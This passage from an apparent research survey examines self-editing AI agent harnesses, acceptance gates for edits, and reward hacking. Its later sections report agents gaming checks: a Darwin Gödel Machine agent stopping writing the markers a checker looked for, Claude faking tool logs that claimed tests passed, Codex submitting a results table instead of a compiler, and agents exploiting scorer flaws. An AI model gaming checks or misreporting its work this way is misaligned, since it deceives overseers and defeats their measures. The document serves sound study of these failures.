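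### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM's selection rule is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents make good parents. Wang and colleagues (2025), who designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reported that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. For example, one agent might score well because of a shortcut that makes its code hard to extend, while another with a modest score might have a much better editor.

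The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores agents by clade-level metaproductivity, which Ren and colleagues call an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 24, 22 and 20. Agent B solves only 24, but its three children solve 30, 33 and 33. DGM would favour A, because A has the higher score and both agents have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour B, because B's clade solved 120 of 240 tasks (50%) and A's solved 96 (40%).

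The program doesn't always build on the clade with the highest success rate, because a clade with few results may have been unlucky. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, it represents each clade's success rate as a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, and builds on the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have wide distributions, so they are sometimes chosen. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew every agent's true value could reproduce the Gödel machine's choices. A real search has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already made.

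### Did the edits repair the failures that prompted them?

DGM appears to learn from its mistakes because it diagnoses a failure and then makes an edit based on the diagnosis. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using DGM's public logs. For most edits, DGM picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random to diagnose. If this choice doesn't influence the edit, the new agent should solve the chosen task about as often as it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

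Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the parent agents' other failures, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the diagnosis had raised the repair rate by eight percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting the increase, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

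The edits could still have been useful. o1 was instructed to propose general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure would help with all of them equally. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

The average edit did little for the overall score. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about seven and broke about six, and the mean gain was 1.1 points. Instead of diagnosing a failed task, DGM sometimes based an edit on a goal that its designers had written in advance, such as avoiding overlong inputs. Across the three SWE-bench runs in the logs, edits based on these goals gained 0.34 points on average, and edits based on a diagnosis gained 0.33.

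He then used a simulation to examine how the best score could reach 50% when the average edit achieves so little. He gave the simulated edits effects that averaged zero but varied widely, and applied DGM's own rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The median best score was 51%. Without an archive it was 24%, close to the 23% in the real run without one. Some edits help by luck, the archive keeps them, and later agents inherit them. The resulting agents really are better, but this process doesn't require a correct diagnosis. He took the simulation's settings from the same logs, so the match shows only that such a process could have produced DGM's results.

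The logs do show one advantage of self-editing. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, rising from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent made every edit, only 33% of attempts succeeded, falling from 42% in the first half to 23% in the second. The starting agent has to overwrite a whole file to change one line, which may explain why it did worse as the code grew less like the original. A higher success rate gives the search more agents to choose from, but there was no sign that better agents made better edits.

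In a separate experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own page of instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. This time the feedback did direct the edits. The revised instructions fixed 51.9% of the failures the model had seen and 27.4% of other failures, but the overall score fell by 19.0 points on average. Much of the loss came from rewriting a line that had kept answers short and in the right format.

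When He planted wrong rules in the instructions, so that many failures had the same cause, the edits raised the score by 5.4 points. Even then the model often misread the problem. One planted rule was to write counts in words, which led to answers such as "five" where the answer key had "5". In six of 12 cases, the model blamed the failure on not following the rule, although following it had caused the failure. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

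A later study by He kept the answer format out of the editable text, and the damage largely disappeared. The study also compared an eight-step editing loop with GEPA. Both methods raised scores by about 14 points when the instructions contained a planted wrong rule, and neither helped on average when they didn't. Whether the instructions contain a fixable fault may therefore matter more than which editing method is used, although He doesn't claim to have established this.

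### Making the improvement procedure editable

DGM never changes the step in which o1 reads a failure and proposes an edit. It also relies on agent editing being a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark should get better at editing itself. This doesn't follow outside coding, since an agent that learns to write better poetry will not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

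*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended DGM to remove both limits. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and decides what to change. In the main experiments, it cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests.

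On the full Polyglot benchmark, this system, DGM-H, rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is comparable to DGM's result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

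| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H, starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-H did about as well as a DGM that researchers had adapted by hand, and the small differences aren't statistically significant. DGM-H is useful because it saves researchers that work. The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss would get half of the decisions right.

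The more important experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving other agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations and measured the gain. The gain was 0.0 with the starting meta agent and 0.630 with the evolved hyperagents. It was 0.620 when they combined the evolved meta agent with the original task agent, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which does the editing.

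Some of the meta agents' additions are easy to understand. One meta agent wrote code to record each generation's score and calculate whether scores were rising. Meta agents also added a memory of conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. A later entry noted that the next change had gone too far, as the resulting agent accepted 94% of papers.

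But here too the starting task agent scored zero because of its answer format. Some of the 0.630 must come from fixing the format, and the paper doesn't report how well the starting agent would have graded with that fix alone. The result shows that evolved meta agents can produce a working agent for a new task when the original meta agent can't, but it provides less evidence about how much better they are at improving an agent that already works.

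### Starting from 49 lines of code

By September 2026, researchers were letting current models edit their whole harness, with widely varying controls on the edits. *Raven* (2026) limits edits to four parts of the harness, keeps the evaluator fixed and stores a bank of alternative versions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that keep their current harness unless enough evidence supports a new one.

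*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) uses far fewer controls. The agent starts as 49 lines of Python containing a short prompt, a command-line tool and a loop. In each of five iterations, it attempts 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The same model, still running in its current harness, then reads the complete records of those attempts and edits that harness. A new version has to run without crashing and stay within a limit on added lines, which falls from 500 to 100, but the procedure doesn't check whether it scores higher than the old version.

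The table gives average scores on tasks that the agents hadn't seen. The engineers' harness is Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

| Model | 49-line start | Engineers' harness | Self-edited harness | Change from start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
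| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The two stronger models matched the engineers' harnesses, though those harnesses scored only four or five points higher than 49 lines of code. Xu repeated the experiment three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and got nearly the same average each time.

Most of the improvement came from preventing crashes. All four models quickly added code that shortens long outputs, limits how long a command can run and trims the conversation when it gets too long. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching a large collection of documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because broad searches no longer returned more text than the model could accept. On four other benchmarks that hadn't been used to develop the changes, the average gain was only 1.6 points and could be due to chance. For the three models that improved, the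 share of wrong answers stayed about the same or rose, because some runs that no longer crashed ended with a wrong answer instead. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain, however, came from tasks that it had previously answered wrongly.

GPT-5.6 Luna made itself worse by misreading a failure, much as Qwen did in He's experiment. Its new code deleted old messages to save space, including users' requests. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until it ran out of time. Luna wrongly blamed the repetition on too long a history and, over three iterations, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made it more likely to lose users' requests.

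The stronger models also made harmful edits. Xu ran GPT-5.6 Sol for two more iterations on a new benchmark, mixing 20 old tasks into each batch to preserve its earlier gains. The last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks on an old benchmark, GAIA2, impossible to complete, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the old tasks in that batch came from that category.

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of research agents. After each project, a leader agent reviews the records and revises the team's research priorities, knowledge and skills for later projects. A revision needs supporting references but doesn't have to improve any result before the team adopts it. The system scored 2.2 points higher than a version of Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Because this comparison is between two complete systems, we can't tell from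 it how much the revisions contributed.

### Do the gains compound?

The 2026 survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* holds that agents that rewrite their own editing tools can compound their gains over successive rounds. For gains to compound, each improvement has to make later ones larger or easier to find. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because the score rose in a simulation by He even though editing did not improve.

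The transfer experiment with hyperagents is the best evidence for compounding. With the same number of iterations on the same new task, the evolved meta agent produced much larger gains than the original. DGM's logs add some support, because self-editing agents produced working versions more often as the run went on. But that rate started at 43% and can't exceed 100%, so the improvement can multiply the number of working agents by at most about 2.3.

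The gains seem to level off in longer runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents keep editing themselves on the grading task for 200 iterations. Earlier experience gave some of them a head start, but they finished at 0.640 and the others at 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In DGM's SWE-bench run, the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Some decline is natural, because each success leaves fewer failures to fix. Xu's agents, for example, mostly fixed crashes, and an agent can fix a particular crash only once.

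The frozen model probably accounts for much of this. A better harness can stop the model from losing information or running out of time, but after that, further progress depends increasingly on what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits DGM, and leave open whether DGM would keep improving in a longer run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

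A stronger test would compare several meta agents from different stages of one run, giving each the same new task, number of iterations and starting agent. The starting agent should already answer in the right format. If the gains compound, later meta agents should keep producing larger improvements than earlier ones. The existing transfer experiment compares the original meta agent with only one later version from each run, so it can't show whether the meta agents kept getting better at improving other agents or did so only once.

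## The test that decides which edits are kept

All the methods described so far produce some bad edits, so their results depend partly on the acceptance gate. GEPA and SkillOpt keep an edit if it raises the score on a set of tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any new agent that can still edit code, and ACE keeps every edit. A gate makes a false acceptance when it keeps an edit that does nothing or does harm, and a false rejection when it discards one that would have helped. For a fixed number of test runs, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

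The most common rule is to keep an edit if the score goes up. Suppose the shop tries its old prompt and an edited one on 40 messages, and the two get the same result on 32 of them. Only the other eight affect the comparison. If the edit makes no real difference, each of the eight is equally likely to favor either prompt, so the edited prompt will win at least five of them, and be kept, 36% of the time.

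### Why the best of 20 equal prompts looks better than it is

The problem gets worse when a search picks the best of many candidates. Suppose it tests 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.07,$$

or about seven points, so most of the prompts will score between 43% and 57%. But the search keeps only the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is 13 points. The winner will appear to solve about 63% of tasks, though it is no better than the other 19.

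Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the winner's score would be about 18 points too high. With 20 candidates, testing each on 200 tasks instead of 50 would halve the error to between six and seven points, but would take four times as many task runs. The effect is smaller when the candidates succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, as lightly edited versions of one prompt often do.

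### What new tasks and repeated runs correct

Held-out tasks remove this bias. If the developer scores the winner on 50 new tasks, its expected score is 50%, because those tasks weren't used to choose it. The new score still has a standard error of seven points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks used in its search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, and selection noise probably explains some of that gap.

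A held-out test works only if the search doesn't use its scores. A developer who keeps rejecting the search's winners until one scores well on the held-out tasks has made those tasks part of the search. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a gate that checks edits on both a held-out set and the tasks whose failures the proposer has read. Every final harness improved on both, and GLM-5's score on AppWorld rose from 44.4% to 85.0%, far too large a gain to be selection noise. The paper's finding that no accepted harness lowered either score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gate rejects harnesses that do.

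Repeated runs correct a different error, which arises because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the winner's 63% came from this variation, running it again on the same 50 tasks will bring the score back towards 50%. But if each prompt reliably solves a particular half of all possible tasks, and the 50 happened to include more of the winner's half, running it again will give 63% every time, and only new tasks will reveal the mistake. Real agents' scores usually contain some of both errors.

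Repeating the entire search, as Xu did with GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much depends on what the proposer happens to write.

### Gates that require stronger evidence

In 2026, several researchers designed gates that require more than a higher score. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares a self-editing agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. PACE runs the old and new prompts on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they get the same result. For each remaining task it places a bet. It begins with wealth $E=1$ and updates it by

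$$E\leftarrow E\times\big(1+\lambda(2w-1)\big),$$

where $w$ is 1 if only the new prompt succeeded and 0 if only the old one did, and $\lambda$ is the share of its wealth that it bets. With the default $\lambda=0.5$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the edit if its wealth reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the wealth will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. PACE can therefore check after every task and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

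*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also counts wins and losses on identical tasks. It calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least that many wins, and accepts the edit only if that probability is below a chosen level. A developer can weight losses more heavily than wins and limit the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

The table shows how the gates would treat three results on 40 tasks. SAGE uses a 5% level here, with wins and losses weighted equally and no limit on broken tasks.

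| Wins and losses | Change in score | Keep any rise | SAGE | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins, 3 losses | +5 points | Accept | Reject (36% by chance) | Reject |
| 5 wins, 0 losses | +12.5 points | Accept | Accept (3% by chance) | Reject (wealth 7.6) |
| 8 wins, 0 losses | +20 points | Accept | Accept (0.4% by chance) | Accept (wealth 25.6) |

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their prompts using 40 practice problems, then checked each accepted edit on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The ordinary rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score, accepted about three edits per run, and 30–42% of them did not improve results on the 120 problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the ordinary rule. A simpler test with a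 fixed number of paired tasks did as well as PACE at choosing edits.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The ordinary rule accepted 13–21 edits per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. Of the edits the ordinary rule accepted, 72–100% brought no improvement. Under that rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest model lost no accuracy even though none of its accepted edits helped, so many of these false acceptances were harmless.

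PACE's guarantee applies to each decision separately, so if an agent proposes 100 useless edits, up to five may still be accepted on average. ZayxShawn also tested only prompt edits and one family of models.

Wang, Xia and colleagues added their gate, SAGE, to SkillOpt and tested it on five benchmarks with four larger models. With DeepSeek-V4 and SkillOpt's ordinary gate, accepted edits made the skill fail 36.5% of the mathematics items and 42.8% of the office-document items it had previously solved. SAGE reduced both rates to zero. Final scores rose by an average of 8.7 points across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting wins and losses contributed 6.2 points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

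These results don't show how many useful edits SAGE accepted. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero, and it would also reach a higher final score than SkillOpt if the edits SkillOpt accepted were harmful enough. The starting skill's score and the number of accepted edits would settle the question, but the paper reports neither.

### Edits that suit only one benchmark

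An edit can reliably improve results on one benchmark and still be useless elsewhere. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed to prevent this. A model first reads each proposed change and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or logic specific to the benchmark. The search also lowers the maximum number of edits the proposer can combine, from three or four at the start to one at the end.

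The gate then compares any gain with a noise band, which is how far the unchanged harness's score moves when the researchers test it repeatedly. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the band was 1.7 points. RRSI rejects a candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than the band. If the gain exceeds the band, the candidate may use more tokens in proportion to the gain. On Terminal-Bench, seven more successes allowed up to 185% more tokens, but one more allowed only 35%. For a coding candidate, a gain within the band doesn't count, so the candidate has to save tokens or add a kind of component that no accepted edit has used before. *AskALCF* also controls for run-to-run variation, using null edits.

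Xia and colleagues ran the search on 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They then tested the harnesses on 40 other tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three different benchmarks of professional work:

| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Three other benchmarks (average) | Million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
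| Search without RRSI's restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI without its acceptance rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| RRSI without its limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted search had the best score on its own tasks, but gained less than a point on the other benchmarks while using more than twice as many tokens as the original harness. This problem barely showed on the 40 held-out legal tasks, where the unrestricted harness scored 88.9 and RRSI's scored 89.2. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can expose luck and memorised answers, but a developer has to test an edit on other kinds of work to find out whether it helps there.

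The noise band doesn't fully account for selecting from many candidates. It measures how much one harness's score varies, but in a search of 20 rounds with two candidates each, 40 candidates have a chance to exceed it by luck.

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the choice of tasks than on the gate. Its practice tasks were built from outside sources and don't overlap with the test benchmarks. The gate checks that the code is valid, has the agent review its own change for tricks that help only on particular tasks, and runs two tasks to look for errors. It doesn't require a higher score. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.4% on Terminal-Bench, or 13 more successes in 267 runs, and from 73.4% to 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are modest, and chance could account for much of the first one, but the search had never used either benchmark.

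### Edits that fix one failure and cause another

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what a gate rejects. The agent in this study edits its operating instructions while it works. A separate program scores each step and alerts the agent when its progress stalls or gets worse. The agent reads the record and writes a new rule. It can't change the gate, the scoring program or the stored test cases.

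The gate tests the rule by replaying up to three past failures like the one that prompted it, along with at most two protected cases, which are past sessions that scored well on at least one metric. It accepts the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The metric that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one of the failures.
- No metric falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

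If the gate can't replay the cases, it checks the next three sessions instead. It accepts the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. When there are no earlier sessions for comparison, the gate treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a single session without the failure is enough. This test can't detect whether the rule makes anything else worse. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate rejected no rules.

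Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched pairs of runs. They used four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four sets of tasks: AppWorld, Terminal-Bench, and simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244.

Replay led to 383 of the rejections and 420 acceptances. Of the rejected rules, 172 hadn't improved the failure that prompted them. The other 211 (55%) had, but they made something worse that had worked before. In one case the task-completion metric fell by 0.60. About a third of the rules that improved their own failure in replay therefore made something else worse. The typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs likewise broke almost as many tasks as it fixed.

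The figure of 211 could be too high or too low. Each verdict is usually based on one replay, in which the gate may compare four metrics in each of five sessions. With up to 20 comparisons, at least one metric could easily fall by 0.05 by chance, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't check whether a second replay would give the same verdict. On the other hand, two protected cases can reveal only a small part of the damage a rule might do, and only sessions in which something went wrong can become protected cases.

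The agents with the harness had a higher average task-completion score in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and on the retail tasks Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701. The harness cost 72% more to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. These results don't show that the gate helped, because the study compared the harness with agents that wrote no rules. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the more informative comparison, with an agent that writes rules and keeps them without a test.

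### Rules that work separately but not together

Accepted rules that are good individually may not work well together. For example, the shop's agent might adopt one rule to keep replies under three sentences and another to explain the refund policy in full. Each rule could pass its own test even though the agent can't follow both.

Tayebati and colleagues observed a decline of this kind with GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld. In the first quarter of the run, when the agent had an average of 13 active rules, it scored 1.7 points higher than the agent without the harness. Its lead shrank to 0.9 points in the second quarter and 0.6 in the third. In the last quarter, with 70 rules, it scored 1.6 points lower, even though every rule had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model, but it isn't possible to tell which from the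 data.

The evidence for a general decline is weak. Of the five configurations with such records, three improved as the run went on. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on AppWorld and was still ahead in the last quarter. Luna's decline has a p-value of 0.02, but the chance that at least one of five configurations would show a p-value that low by luck is about one in ten.

The harness has a second check for this problem, which replays all the stored cases with all the active rules. It didn't prevent Luna's decline. It flags a drop of at least 0.05 in a stored case, while Luna's loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. Periodically comparing the whole rule set with the original instructions on new tasks would be better suited to finding such a loss.

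### Writing a useful edit and making use of it

A gate tests an edit with one model, and another model might get a different result from the same edit. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measures a model's ability to write edits that help agents (harness-updating) and its ability to do better with an edited harness (harness-benefit).

The experiment on updating kept the same three agents and had seven models write the edits. The choice of model made little difference, at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the seven, raised scores by 3.8 points, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. For one task, these two models wrote skills with essentially the same steps.

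The model that used the edits mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B up to 4.4, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to 2.6. Opus already did well, so it had less to gain. Qwen3-32B loaded the skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models, and it followed the skills' instructions less closely as a task went on. These gains are somewhat too high because Lin, Wu and colleagues report each agent's best result from three writers, and the best of three is partly luck.

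In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna badly damaged its own harness, while stronger models improved theirs. This seems to contradict the finding about writers, but a weak model may be good enough to write advice and still not good enough to write code. Lin, Wu and colleagues let the models change only skills, prompts and memories. Luna could also change the code that manages the conversation, where a mistake can delete the user's request.

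The test that decides whether to keep an edit should run with the model that will use the edit. If a skill fails the test, the developer should check whether the agent opened the skill's file before concluding that the text is at fault.

### What a strict gate rejects

Strict gates also reject real improvements, especially small ones. Suppose an edit fixes 15% of the shop's messages and breaks 5%, a net gain of ten percentage points. On 40 messages, it will typically have six wins and two losses, which brings PACE's wealth to about 2.8, far below the threshold of 20. PACE would need about 115 messages on average to accept the edit. The rule of keeping every edit that raises the score would usually accept it after 40.

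ZayxShawn's experiments also show that stricter rules can miss real improvements. When the available improvement was about 18 points, the ordinary rule achieved all of it, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. PACE achieved 14 points with no false acceptances. A stricter gate that corrected for the number of tests missed an improvement of about 57 points at its most cautious setting. ZayxShawn recommends a looser threshold or more test tasks when real gains are likely to be small and missing one would be worse than accepting a bad edit.

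A strict test can also prevent a better agent from being found, because it would discard versions like the two lower-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. An archive keeps such versions available for further editing without deploying them. This suits a search before deployment, because the developer can explore freely and apply a strict test to the version that customers will use. An agent that edits itself while serving customers usually doesn't keep exploration separate from deployment, so each edit it accepts can affect the next customer.

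## Edits that raise the score without improving the work

PACE and SAGE test whether an edit really raises the score, but they can't test whether the score measures the right thing. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. An edit that does this can pass even a very strict gate, because the rise is real and will appear again on new tasks scored the same way.

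Suppose the shop's metric counts a message as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. The proposer reads some long exchanges and adds an instruction to end every reply with "Your case is now closed". Fewer customers write back, whether or not they got their refunds, so the score rises. The proposer may have added the instruction only to make replies clearer. The gate only compares scores, so it keeps this edit as it would a real improvement.

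Longer searches are more likely to find edits that raise the score without improving the work. If one edit in 100 exploits the metric, a search that tries 200 edits has an 87% chance of trying at least one that does. If that edit raises the score more than real improvements do, the search will keep it and build on it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks. In one search, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. An early candidate was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Another candidate contained no compiler, only a 2,900-line table of results that Codex had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

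Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote code that was too narrow. One database passed all the visible tests, which each covered a single feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. Zhao and colleagues don't think the agents did this deliberately.

### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a score in a side experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered its agents. When the context grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, adds in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the fake log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

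Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop Claude from imitating tool calls. The starting agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, so the same markers in Claude's own text showed that Claude was imitating a call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, which the researchers considered enough because the fault usually affected several tasks at once. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no imitation tool calls, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to Claude. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the functions that checked for them.

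The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points out of 2 without evading the checker. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting made-up tool results from Claude's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the starting agent, but it did so by no longer writing the markers the checker looked for, which left the problem unsolved.

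A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". This looks like ordinary tidying, and the edit alone can't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. Agent 114 had the highest score in the archive regardless of the model's intent.

Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking happened more often when they didn't hide the checking functions, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions didn't prevent it, because the markers were in code that the agents could edit. The researchers caught the change because the archive records every edit and which agent it came from. Sakana AI considers this case easy to detect, but wants more work on preventing such attempts.

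### What the 73.8% counts

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the SpecBench team, measured how often visible progress fails to carry over to the real task. Despite the title, the agents improved other code, not their own harnesses, but they used the same cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting.

The study used two sets of tasks:

- **KernelBench:** 43 tasks in which the agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed by itself. The hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel.
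- **ALE-Bench:** 10 problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5 each worked in five configurations, which differed only in when the model stopped to review its own work for signs of reward hacking. Each run lasted 100 steps. Three runs of every combination of model, configuration and task made a total of 1,935 kernel runs and 450 ALE-Bench runs.

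The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations. The KernelBench figure also includes cases where the hidden test failed altogether.

These percentages are based on outcomes, and nobody judged whether a model had cheated. A kernel that is twice as fast counts as a hack if training spends so little time in it that total training time doesn't change. On ALE-Bench, the "hack" label covers ordinary overfitting to the visible cases. The study shows that visible gains often don't reflect useful ones, but it doesn't show how often models deliberately exploit a scorer.

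More searching made the mismatch worse. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a hidden gain after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

Self-review had no consistent effect on the rate of reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
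| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, since it would be odd for reviews to help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench.

### Four gamed scorers

Ganesan (2026) reports four more cases in *Infinity Machine*, which describes a system that looks for solutions to research problems. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the solutions, and a program scored them. The system can also edit its own harness, but all four cases involve solutions to outside problems.

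The first task was to build the smallest possible transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) that could add two ten-digit numbers. A legitimate solution had five parameters. A later agent reduced this to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. The agent mentioned this in its final message under the heading "Review risk".

In the second case, agents searched for the largest possible quantum error-correcting code. The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so a failed attempt at size 25 scored higher (0.8127) than a valid code of size 24 (0.80).

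The other two cases come from a search for planets in a space telescope's records of starlight. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. The first scorer accepted single dips of 500–1200%, even though a star can't dim by more than 100%. It also gave credit for about 90 easily found pairs of stars that eclipse each other. Ganesan then capped the credit for some kinds of object. One agent wrote in its notebook that the remaining credit was in the uncapped kinds, and submitted 240 single dips and 39 supposed planets based on two dips each.

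The agents had disclosed two of the four exploits in their notebooks before Ganesan found them in the scores, and he recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect gaming. Of the 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight got at least part of their gain from a flaw in a scorer that he later fixed.

### What each method would miss

Developers can look for gamed scores by running hidden tests, by reading the code and run records, or by setting an alarm for implausibly large gains. The table applies these methods to five of the cases above, with the alarm set at 30% of the scoring scale. Where nobody tried a method, the result shown is inferred from how the case worked.

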